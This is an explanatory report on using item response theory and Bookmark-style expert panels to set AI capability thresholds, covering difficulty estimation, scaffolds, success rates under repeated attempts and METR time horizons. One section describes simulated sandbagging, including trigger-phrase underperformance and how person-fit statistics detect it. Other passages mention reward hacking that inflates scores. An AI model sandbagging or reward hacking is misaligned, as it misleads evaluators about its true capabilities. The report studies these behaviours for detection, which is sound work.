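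Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28 percent of their fitted discrimination in the second half. An item that happens to separate a small group of models perfectly gets a very high discrimination estimate. The researchers then regularised the fit by adding prior distributions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values. This raised the share kept to 68 percent on AdvBench, and from 38 to 76 percent on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

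This instability is a reason to prefer RP50 for AI tasks, since RP50 locations don't depend on discrimination. If the fitted discrimination is 3 but the true value is 28 percent of that, the estimated RP67 location is 0.61 logits too low. If the true value is 68 percent of the fitted one, the error is 0.11 logits.

Models are also related to one another in ways that most students aren't. Developers release several sizes and versions of the same model, and train new models on the output of older ones. Of the 192 models in the safety study, 36 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Suppose a sample of 30 models includes five from each of six developers, and the successes and failures of models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for ability. The usual formula for clustered samples divides 30 by 1 + 4 × 0.5, so these 30 models provide as much information as 10 unrelated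 ones. The standard error of a typical item's difficulty rises from 0.41 to 0.71 logits.

Researchers can exclude near-copies by selecting models whose answers are not too similar. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 models, selected so that no two had records of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. This rule can also exclude unrelated models that happen to be equally strong, since they too will pass the easy items and fail the hard ones.

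### One ability or several

An ordered booklet makes sense only if "harder" means roughly the same thing on every page. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this across eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to see how few underlying abilities could explain the results. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted poorly, two explained 69 percent, and three explained 77 percent.

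The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A model scores well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Refusing more often can therefore raise its score on HarmBench and lower it on OR-Bench-Hard. Abilities on the two benchmarks correlate negatively, so no single order of difficulty could cover both.

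These benchmarks measure how safely a model behaves, not what it can do. The "correct" response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so a model that could write working malware but declines gets the same mark as one that declines and couldn't have written it. We therefore can't infer from the 47 percent whether dangerous capabilities form one scale or several. The evidence about method, such as how unstable the discriminations were with a small cohort, does carry over to capability tests.

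Even one benchmark can mix several traits. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench responses, fitted various IRT models to the rest, and measured how well each predicted the hidden ones. They used log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The two-parameter model with one ability scored 0.470, while a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258. Adding a guessing parameter to the one-ability model lowered its score to 0.322, about 70 percent of that improvement, but the three-ability model still predicted the hidden responses better.

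They also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated tendency to refuse. The two groups passed a handful of items at different rates. Most of these differences disappeared once the researchers matched models on narrower scores, such as refusals of copyright requests alone. The AQA trial found a similar problem with Foundation and Higher candidates, for whom the order of some science items differed. The evidence from the AI comparison is much more limited because it included only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

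Capability benchmarks give more support to a general scale. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor across the benchmarks of a public leaderboard. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analysed 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks without specifying what any benchmark was meant to measure. It found two abilities, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. Scores on the six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the general reasoning ability at 0.67 to 0.97. For coding agents, Bulut found that the Rasch and two-parameter models produced almost identical ability estimates (correlation 0.995).

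Once a scale like this exists, an evaluator could also place each new model on it using far fewer tasks. In Bulut's data, a new agent attempted 25 tasks, each chosen to match its estimated ability so far. The resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500 tasks.

But a general factor across many models doesn't guarantee a single order near a trigger. A sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will show a strong general factor, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Models of similar overall strength can still rank differently on different skills. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimated separate abilities for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. MiniMax-M1 was 1.3 logits ahead of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 in coding but 0.2 behind in cybersecurity, where the difference was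 well within the error of the estimates. A cut on the coding scale could therefore separate two models that are about equally able to carry out a cyberattack.

The leaderboard study also found that benchmarks with similar content were still related after it accounted for the general factor. The general scale is probably good enough to show a panel which tasks are far too easy or far too hard. But for tasks near the bookmark, the evaluator needs evidence that the difficulty order holds within the specific capability named in the trigger. An online textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab adds that statistics alone can't show whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. A set of tasks could fit the Rasch model perfectly and still measure puzzle-solving instead of skill at attacking real networks.

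### The scaffold as part of the examinee

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that supplies the model's tools, prompts and retries. When an agent succeeds, the response matrix doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to each. Bulut tried to separate them using 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The analysis treats an agent's ability as a sum:

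ability = model effect + scaffold effect + effect of the particular pair

Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53 percent of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38 percent and the particular combination of the two for 9 percent. These shares are hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models, and the shares became 81, 14 and 5 percent. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. In 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, the shares were 88, 8 and 4 percent.

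Scaffold effects that account for a small share of the variance can still move a model across a cut. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation of the scaffold effects was about 0.47 logits. The five-item example in the first section had a model of ability 1.2 and possible cuts at 0.81 and 1.61. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise that model to 1.67, above both cuts.

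A scaffold's effect on performance depends on the model, so no scaffold is best for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 53 percent of tasks, its best result, in an agent scaffold built by the company EPAM. GPT-4o completed 26 percent in the same scaffold, one of its worst results, and 38 to 39 percent in two others.

Evaluators can run every model in one reference scaffold when they estimate task difficulties, which keeps the scaffold from distorting the comparison. Bulut's results suggest that this works reasonably well. Model effects estimated from other scaffolds correlated at 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminal-Bench's reference scaffold. For the decision about a trigger, evaluators should use the strongest scaffold available for each model, because that decision concerns what people could do with the model after release.

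Leaderboard data also contain errors. In two of the 168 SWE-bench runs that Bulut downloaded, the task results contradicted the reported score. One had a reported score of 69.6 percent, but its file marked every task as a failure. Including the two runs would have increased the variance of the pair effect more than fivefold.

### Why dangerous tasks are hard to place

Tests of dangerous capabilities usually have fewer tasks than tests of general knowledge. CyBench, a widely used cybersecurity benchmark, has 40 tasks, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. In each task, the agent has to break into a system and find hidden text. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* combined 39 of these tasks with 78 from InterCode, a similar collection, into one scale fitted to results from about two dozen models. The paper's science scale had 608 questions.

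The 95 percent intervals for the models' abilities extend 0.28 to 0.42 logits on either side of the estimate in cybersecurity, but only 0.09 to 0.16 in science. GLM-5.1, the strongest model on the cybersecurity scale, has an estimated ability of 2.12, with an interval from 1.70 to 2.54. If the cut were anywhere in that range, the evaluator couldn't say with confidence which side the model was on. The cybersecurity scale also leaves out the strongest commercial models, because the main analysis required models whose reasoning is visible.

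More tasks would help, but they are expensive to run. Running one agent through SWE-bench Verified can cost hundreds of dollars, and a realistic attack on a network takes longer than most of the benchmark's bug fixes. Some tasks also have to stay secret. A developer with a private task about biological weapons can run it on its own models, but those models are few and closely related, and rival developers won't have access to the task.

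The most basic difficulty is tasks that no model solves. In this invented example, six models attempt five tasks, and the models' abilities are known from other tasks.

| Model | Ability | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
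| F | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated difficulty | | none | −0.7 | 1.0 | none | none |

Tasks 2 and 3 have difficulty estimates, though each has a standard error of nearly a logit. Task 4 has no finite estimate because all six models failed it. Under the Rasch model, the chance of all six failing is 29 percent if the task's difficulty is 2, 61 percent if it is 3, 83 percent if it is 4 and 97 percent if it is 6. The chance keeps rising with difficulty, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. The same is true of task 5, and the results don't show which of the two is harder.

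Twenty-seven of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were not solved by any run in Bulut's data, so Bulut had to leave them out of the two-parameter fit. Losing 5 percent of the tasks hardly matters for a general leaderboard, but those may be the only tasks at the right difficulty for a capability threshold that no existing model has reached.

Task 1 has the opposite problem. Every model passes it, so its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. A benchmark made up mostly of such tasks is saturated and can no longer separate the models. Stewart and colleagues started with four sets of harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, but could analyse only HarmBench because average pass rates on the other three were already between 92 and 94 percent. A cybersecurity booklet can go from too hard to too easy within a few model releases, leaving a short period in which model results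 can be used to order its pages by difficulty.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

An AI model may refuse to answer a question it could answer correctly, whereas a student who leaves a question blank usually doesn't know the answer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Ai2's version counts refusing or failing to provide that knowledge as the desired response. Models with weaker general reasoning tended to score higher on this version (a correlation of −0.89), and scores had no significant correlation with safety.

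An evaluator could reverse the scoring to get a scale of hazardous knowledge, but a refusal would then count as ignorance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 percent of a set of equally difficult questions and refuses a random half of them. It answers 40 percent correctly, which lowers its estimated ability by 1.8 logits. Ai2's correlations suggest that refusals had only a small effect on WMDP scores in its sample. But the models in that sample all have open weights and date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer commercial models with stricter safeguards could behave differently.

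Refusals can also change the order of the booklet. Models are more likely to refuse a task that mentions a weapon than an equally difficult task in neutral wording. If refusals are scored as failures, the first task would appear later in the booklet, and a panelist with the relevant expertise might correctly object that it is out of order. Recording refusals separately from failures would remove much of the problem, as would testing versions of the models that developers haven't trained to refuse.

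Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because the responses look like real attempts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated it on HarmBench by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to one category of harm or to prompts containing a trigger phrase.

The researchers first used a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for someone of the estimated ability. Testing agencies use such statistics to look for cheating. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones produces an improbable pattern. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary models, the statistic flagged at least 80 percent of the selective runs under every wording of the instruction. It flagged only 35 percent of the runs in which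 the model was cautious on every item, because the answers in those runs resembled those of an ordinary model with a different ability, typically 1.7 logits from the model's own.

Comparing each result with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84 percent of these uniform runs. A newly trained model has no earlier estimate, however, so a strong one that sandbagged uniformly in a capability test would look like an ordinary weak model. The experiment also used models that followed an explicit instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that models trained to underperform might be harder to catch.

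### Priors, shared tasks and transcripts

A prior distribution gives every task a finite difficulty, including a task that no model solves. For task 4 in the table, a normal prior with mean 0 gives a difficulty of 1.5 if its standard deviation is 1, 2.6 if it is 2, and 3.3 if it is 3. The results show only that the task is hard, so the exact value depends on the analyst's choice of prior. Task 5 would get the same value as task 4, so the prior can't put them in order either. Priors are far more useful for tasks with some successes and some failures, as the split-half results showed.

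Shared tasks can keep a scale stable as models improve. A new fit usually sets zero at the average ability of the models in the sample, so the same task appears easier when the sample is stronger. Suppose three tasks had difficulties of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 logits among last year's models and −0.9, −0.1 and 0.5 among this year's. The difficulties fell by 1.07 logits on average, so last year's cut of 1.2 corresponds to 0.13 on the new scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gets a similar result by fitting all the models together once and keeping the task properties fixed for each later period.

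Linking also allows different AI models to attempt different tasks, which saves money when tasks are expensive. A plain average would favour the AI models that were given easier tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compared averages with the two-parameter IRT model on simulated results with many gaps, and concluded that only the IRT model reliably recovers the true ranking. The simulation generated its results from a two-parameter model, so it shows what linking can achieve when the IRT model is correct.

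The intrinsic difficulty of the shared tasks must not change, but AI tasks can leak into training data. If the newer models had been trained on a solution to the third task, the task's difficulty might have fallen to −0.6 instead of 0.5. The average change would then be 1.43 logits, and the cut would drop to −0.23. An evaluator can look for a task that has moved much further than the others, but this is hard when every estimate has an error of 0.4 logits.

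Saturated tasks may still provide some information if evaluators look at how models solved them. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a language model read pairs of successful transcripts for the same task and picked the one it judged to be from the more capable model. The researchers used these comparisons to predict newer models' abilities on harder tasks, with about a fifth of the squared error that resulted from assigning every new model the average ability of the older ones. The method failed badly for the first generation of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, more than enough to put a model on the wrong side of a cut score. The comparisons were therefore least reliable when a new kind of model appeared, which is when a developer would most need a warning.

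### Difficulty from rubric ratings

The remaining option is to measure a task's difficulty without using models' results. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding of other minds. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and has three example tasks at every level. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from existing benchmarks and checked its ratings against human ones.

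In one classic puzzle, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while she was away. The puzzle might be rated 4 for its demand on understanding other minds and 0 for its demand on quantitative reasoning. An AI system's abilities are rated on the same scales. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system is predicted to fail because the task requires more of the second ability than the system has.

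The ratings don't depend on which models an evaluator has. A task that every model fails can still be rated, and a developer can rate a secret task without sending it to anyone else. Human completion time, which some evaluators use to measure difficulty, has the same advantage. Two of the rubrics address familiar causes of misleading results. Atypicality accounts for the chance that a model has seen a similar task in training, and volume accounts for tasks that are hard only because they combine many easy steps. A separate rating from 0 to 100, called unguessability, accounts for guessing in multiple-choice formats. In tests on 15 language models, the ratings gave better predictions than other methods did, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

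A Bookmark panel would still need the tasks in a single order, but each of the 18 rubrics gives its own. Sorting a cybersecurity booklet by logical reasoning alone would put a task that needs little reasoning but a lot of specialist knowledge too early. The levels are also coarse, so many tasks would tie. The top level includes everything from 5 upward, and the tasks nearest a trigger may fall there.

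Ratings and results can be combined. In the model that Bulut used, a task's difficulty is the sum of a part predicted from its features and a part that the features don't explain:

b = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here each x could be a rubric rating, and the β values come from tasks that some models pass and others fail. For a task that every model fails, the predicted difficulty replaces the arbitrary centre of the prior. How much this helps depends on how well the features predict difficulty. Bulut's feature was the software project each task came from, and it explained only 7 percent of the variance. If rubric ratings explained 60 percent, and difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the unexplained part would still have a standard deviation of 0.95. The booklet's last pages would then have a rough order based on evidence, but it would be uncertain enough that a panel of experts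 could reasonably disagree with it.

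## Measurements of success rates under repeated attempts

Once evaluators have ordered AI tasks by difficulty, they need a response probability (RP) to turn a bookmark into a cut score. The choice between 50, 67 and 80 percent is largely a convention in tests of people, but it has practical consequences for AI systems because evaluators can count how often a model succeeds at a task, and anyone misusing the model can try again after a failure.

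### Counting a success rate

An evaluator can run an AI model on one task 100 times and count the successes. Models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same task can go differently, and a fresh run has no memory of the last one. Pupils rarely answer the same item twice, and would remember it if they did, so a pupil's 67 percent chance of success is an inference from how other pupils of similar ability did.

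The standard error of a rate p measured over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 67 percent, the standard error is 19 percentage points with 6 runs, 9 with 30 and 5 with 100. Low rates are easy to miss, since a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing six runs out of six. To rule out a rate of 10 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, an evaluator needs 29 runs with no successes, and ruling out a rate of 1 percent or more takes 299.

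A success rate averaged over tasks doesn't show whether a model's results vary between tasks or between runs of the same task. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, usually runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about 50 percent mostly reflects which tasks it could do, and only partly luck from one run to the next.

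In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length, the expected figure would be about 60 percent. The 67 percent success rate given to Bookmark panelists is ambiguous because it could describe repeated attempts at one task or the share of similar tasks that a model completes. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by reporting a separate rate for each task.

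### One success in several tries, or success every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | Tries needed for a 90% chance of one success | Success on all of 4 tries |
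|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 230 | almost never |
| 10% | 65% | 22 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 4 | 6% |
| 67% | almost certain | 3 | 20% |
| 80% | almost certain | 2 | 41% |

A model that succeeds on one try in ten has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, and about a 90 percent chance in 22 tries. But it almost never succeeds four times in a row.

These formulas apply to a single task with a known success rate. Using an average over many tasks instead can give badly wrong answers. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task in its mixed third. Its average over all the tasks is then 50 percent, and the first formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries. But the model would succeed within ten tries on only 67 percent of the tasks, because it never succeeds on the last third. The average also makes the model look less reliable than it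 is. The model would succeed on all four of four tries 35 percent of the time, while the second formula gives 6 percent.

The average success rate across targets is the right measure for an attacker who can switch targets. Suppose a model can always break into one company in ten and never into the other nine. Attacking one randomly chosen company 22 times gives a 10 percent chance of success, but attacking 22 randomly chosen companies once each gives a 90 percent chance. A criminal looking for any victim who will pay ransom can spread attempts across companies, while a spy who wants one ministry's files has to keep attacking the same target.

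### When repeated attempts help an attacker

Attempts on the same target are independent only if each one starts fresh and the target stays the same. A defender who fixes a weakness after the third attempt lowers the chance of success on the fourth. An attacker who studies each failure and changes the instructions can do better than the formula predicts.

The attacker must also be able to afford failure. If each failed try has a chance q of ending the whole campaign, for instance by alerting the defender, the chance of ever succeeding is

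p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each try, and each failure has a 20 percent chance of being noticed and ending the attack, the overall chance of success is at most 36 percent, however many tries the attacker had planned. If failures go unnoticed, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds.

Finally, somebody has to recognise the success among the failures. This is easy with a working password, but much harder when a model writes 22 laboratory protocols and only two or three would work. An attacker who can't tell them apart must pick at random, and still has only about a 10 percent chance of choosing one that works. An imperfect check becomes less reliable as the model's success rate falls. If a check accepts every working protocol and 5 percent of the faulty ones, 69 percent of the accepted protocols work when the success rate is 10 percent,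 but only 17 percent work when it is 1 percent.

### Why caution calls for a lower response probability

Under the Rasch model, RP10 places an item 2.20 logits below its difficulty. In the five-item example with the bookmark on item 4, changing from RP67 to RP10 lowers the cut from 0.81 to −2.10. A capability trigger therefore takes effect earlier under a lower RP if the bookmark stays in the same place.

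A low response probability (RP) is the cautious choice for AI capability thresholds, because the worse mistake is to leave a dangerous model without safeguards. This is the opposite of the National Research Council's advice for licensing, which is to use a high RP.

A panel that adjusted perfectly would cancel this effect by moving its bookmark to a harder task under RP10. But a panel can't make this adjustment when the trigger already specifies the task. If a developer promises extra security once a model can take over a simulated company network, nobody has to imagine a borderline model, and the RP determines how often the model must succeed before the promise applies. The RP is then part of the policy, and whoever is responsible for the trigger should choose it openly.

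Item locations at a low RP, such as RP10, depend heavily on discrimination, which is hard to estimate from a small number of models. In the earlier example of an item with a badly overestimated discrimination, the error in its location grows from 0.61 logits at RP67 to 1.88 at RP10. Evaluators can avoid this error for an existing model by running the model on the task repeatedly and counting its successes.

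False successes also matter more at low success rates. AI agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. If a model succeeds 7 percent of the time and gets credit for 3 percent of its failures, its measured success rate is about 10 percent. METR has people review runs that its software flags as possible reward hacks. Broken tasks lower the measured rate and matter most at high success rates. If one task in five is impossible, no model can average more than 80 percent.

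### Matching the rate to the threat

In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, proposes a procedure that can use a low RP. Evaluators group their tests by difficulty, run each one several times, and plot the percentage of successful attempts at each difficulty level. The curve usually starts near 100 percent and falls to nearly zero. Evaluators take the model's capability level to be the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset success rate, such as 10 percent.

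This fits easily with a bookmark. A panel would mark the difficulty level that a trigger describes, and the trigger would apply to any model whose curve is at 10 percent or more at that level. But Irregular's curve averages over all the tests at a level. Suppose a model tries each of ten tests ten times and succeeds ten times in total. It could have succeeded every time on one test, or once on each. More tries would add little in the first case, but in the second the model would solve every test given enough tries. Evaluators should report both the average and the number of tests with at least one success.

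The preset rate can come from the threat itself. If an attacker can afford k independent tries, and the developer wants the trigger to apply once the attacker's overall chance of success reaches T, the rate per try is

RP = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/k)

| Tries the attacker can afford | RP for a 50% overall chance | RP for a 90% overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 21% | 54% |
| 10 | 7% | 21% |
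| 100 | 0.7% | 2.3% |

A rate of 10 percent suits threats where an attacker can try perhaps ten or twenty times with little effort or risk and can see which attempt worked. An example is searching for flaws in a program on one's own computer, since nobody else notices the failures and a crash shows that an attempt worked. If the attacker can try hundreds of times, even 10 percent is too high.

A success rate of 50 percent suits cases where attackers get only one or two tries, such as entering a closely watched network. It is also the easiest rate to defend statistically and a sensible choice for comparing models.

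An 80 percent rate makes sense when the danger depends on reliability, as with an agent that has to work for weeks without correction. Even that may be too low, because a model that succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks completes ten in a row only 11 percent of the time. A high rate is also the cautious choice when the capability protects people. A developer that relies on one model to catch another's sabotage should want strong evidence that the monitor usually succeeds.

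The number of tries alone doesn't determine the rate, because T depends on the harm. If the model's success rate is 10 percent, an attacker who gets one try at spreading a deadly virus has a 10 percent chance of success. Few governments would wait for that chance to reach 50 percent before requiring safeguards.

Many threats also require several capabilities together. Irregular notes that a model that can only write deceptive emails is no danger as an autonomous attacker of large networks, but that this changes dramatically if it also has some ability to exploit systems and move between them. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the model has a 10 percent chance of success each time it tries one. The whole attack succeeds once in a thousand tries if any failure ends it, but 73 percent of the time if the attacker can try each stage up to 22 times.

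Evaluators can overestimate the chance of completing a long attack if they test its stages separately and multiply the success rates, as they may do when repeating the whole attack is impractical. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open models shorter and longer versions of a task whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the average accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of this drop. The task was artificial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to cyberattacks, but evaluators should still run at least some attacks from start to finish.

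### METR's time horizon

METR already reads task lengths off a curve at chosen success rates. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model finishes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. For each model, it then fits a logistic curve:

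ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β says how much the log odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. Solving for the length at a chosen RP gives

log₂(t_RP) = (α − ln(RP / (1 − RP))) / β

A higher RP gives a shorter horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These figures imply a β of about 0.56, which lets us calculate the horizon at any other success rate.

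| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 67% | about 57 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 10% | about 34 hours |

The RP therefore strongly affects when a trigger applies. On METR's original plot, horizons doubled about every four months. If that pace and GPT-5's β held, models would reach a 10 percent success rate on tasks of a given length about 16 months before they reached 50 percent and about two years before 80 percent.

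The 34-hour figure is only an illustration. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it used until November 2026. The formula also has only two parameters, so it can't fit the two ends of the curve separately. In a January note, METR (2026) acknowledged that a model's 80 percent horizon can fall when it does better on tasks it completes 20 percent of the time. A developer that wants to use a 10 percent rate should run its model many times on tasks near the trigger, rather than extend a curve fitted mainly to other tasks.

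An 80 percent horizon can be read from the average curve or from the curve for a typical task. The average curve is flatter because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates the two curves with an item response model, and the 80 percent horizon changes about tenfold depending on which is used.

An 80 percent horizon doesn't show how long a task can be if a model must succeed on every run. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the tasks that models complete four times out of four. The task length at which models do this half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be nearly eight times shorter for a curve with GPT-5's slope. The smaller measured difference means that models are more consistent on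 individual tasks than their average curves suggest.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. The results had also become sensitive to the method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

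METR published a larger task suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks, but the human times for most of them are estimates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

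It also includes tasks where success is harder to recognise. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, and METR rated it "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Repeated attempts are least useful for work like this, since a person has to judge every result.

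Recent estimates of 80 percent time horizons depend heavily on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons for tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI models with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The staff tasks give horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding extrapolations are roughly nine hours (33 times as long) and six hours (41 times as long). Naam takes this as evidence that the chart is misleading about real work. For a capability trigger, the comparison shows that a success rate measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks may not apply to messier ones. Some attacks are more like the tidy tasks, because the attacker knows at once whether the attack worked.

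### Ordering a booklet by human time

A Bookmark booklet could also list its tasks in order of human completion time, including tasks that no model has solved. Panelists can easily understand the difference between a ten-minute task and a two-day one. This order is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's earlier suite of 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f, shared by all the systems:

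ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

The second model is a form of the Rasch model. It treats a task's difficulty as the sum of the difficulty predicted from how long the task takes humans, an effect for the group of similar tasks it belongs to, and a remainder specific to the task.

Tasks that took humans longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both curved models predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curved and straight models nearly coincided.

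In a booklet sorted by human time, tasks between 2 and 30 minutes would therefore be in nearly random order of difficulty for AI. A panelist who moved the bookmark from a 4-minute task to a 15-minute one would seem to demand far more, but the required ability would hardly change. Organisers could mark these tasks as tied or sort them by models' results, which are plentiful for short tasks.

Triggers for dangerous capabilities usually concern much longer tasks, but the suite had none longer than about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become flat or steep again past that point. Few models have completed such tasks, so there is little data to check this. The relationship between human time and AI success can also fail outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found a low correlation between the two on video understanding tasks.

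The human times are uncertain too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and also updated 53. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's value instead. The other times typically come from about four attempts, and the average excludes failed attempts.

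*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through METR's calculations. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, about the same as the difference between GPT-5's 50 and 67 percent horizons.

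An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor leaves the booklet's order unchanged, but errors that vary from task to task can change it. If individual times have a typical spread of a factor of 2.3 and each task's time is the geometric mean of four attempts, a one-hour task and a two-hour task would appear in the wrong order about 12 percent of the time. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias the check couldn't test. Hard tasks would then look shorter than they should and come too early in the booklet.

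*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating difficulty from models' results, then converting it into minutes using tasks with known human times. This removes the need for a new human study with every benchmark, and tasks between 2 and 30 minutes would be ordered by how models performed on them. The method is less useful for tasks that every model fails, which still need a human time or an expert's rating. For those, organisers could show panelists a range of plausible positions in the booklet. For example, a task estimated at 40 hours with an uncertainty factor of 2.3 could belong anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

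## Expert panels that judged AI tasks in order of difficulty

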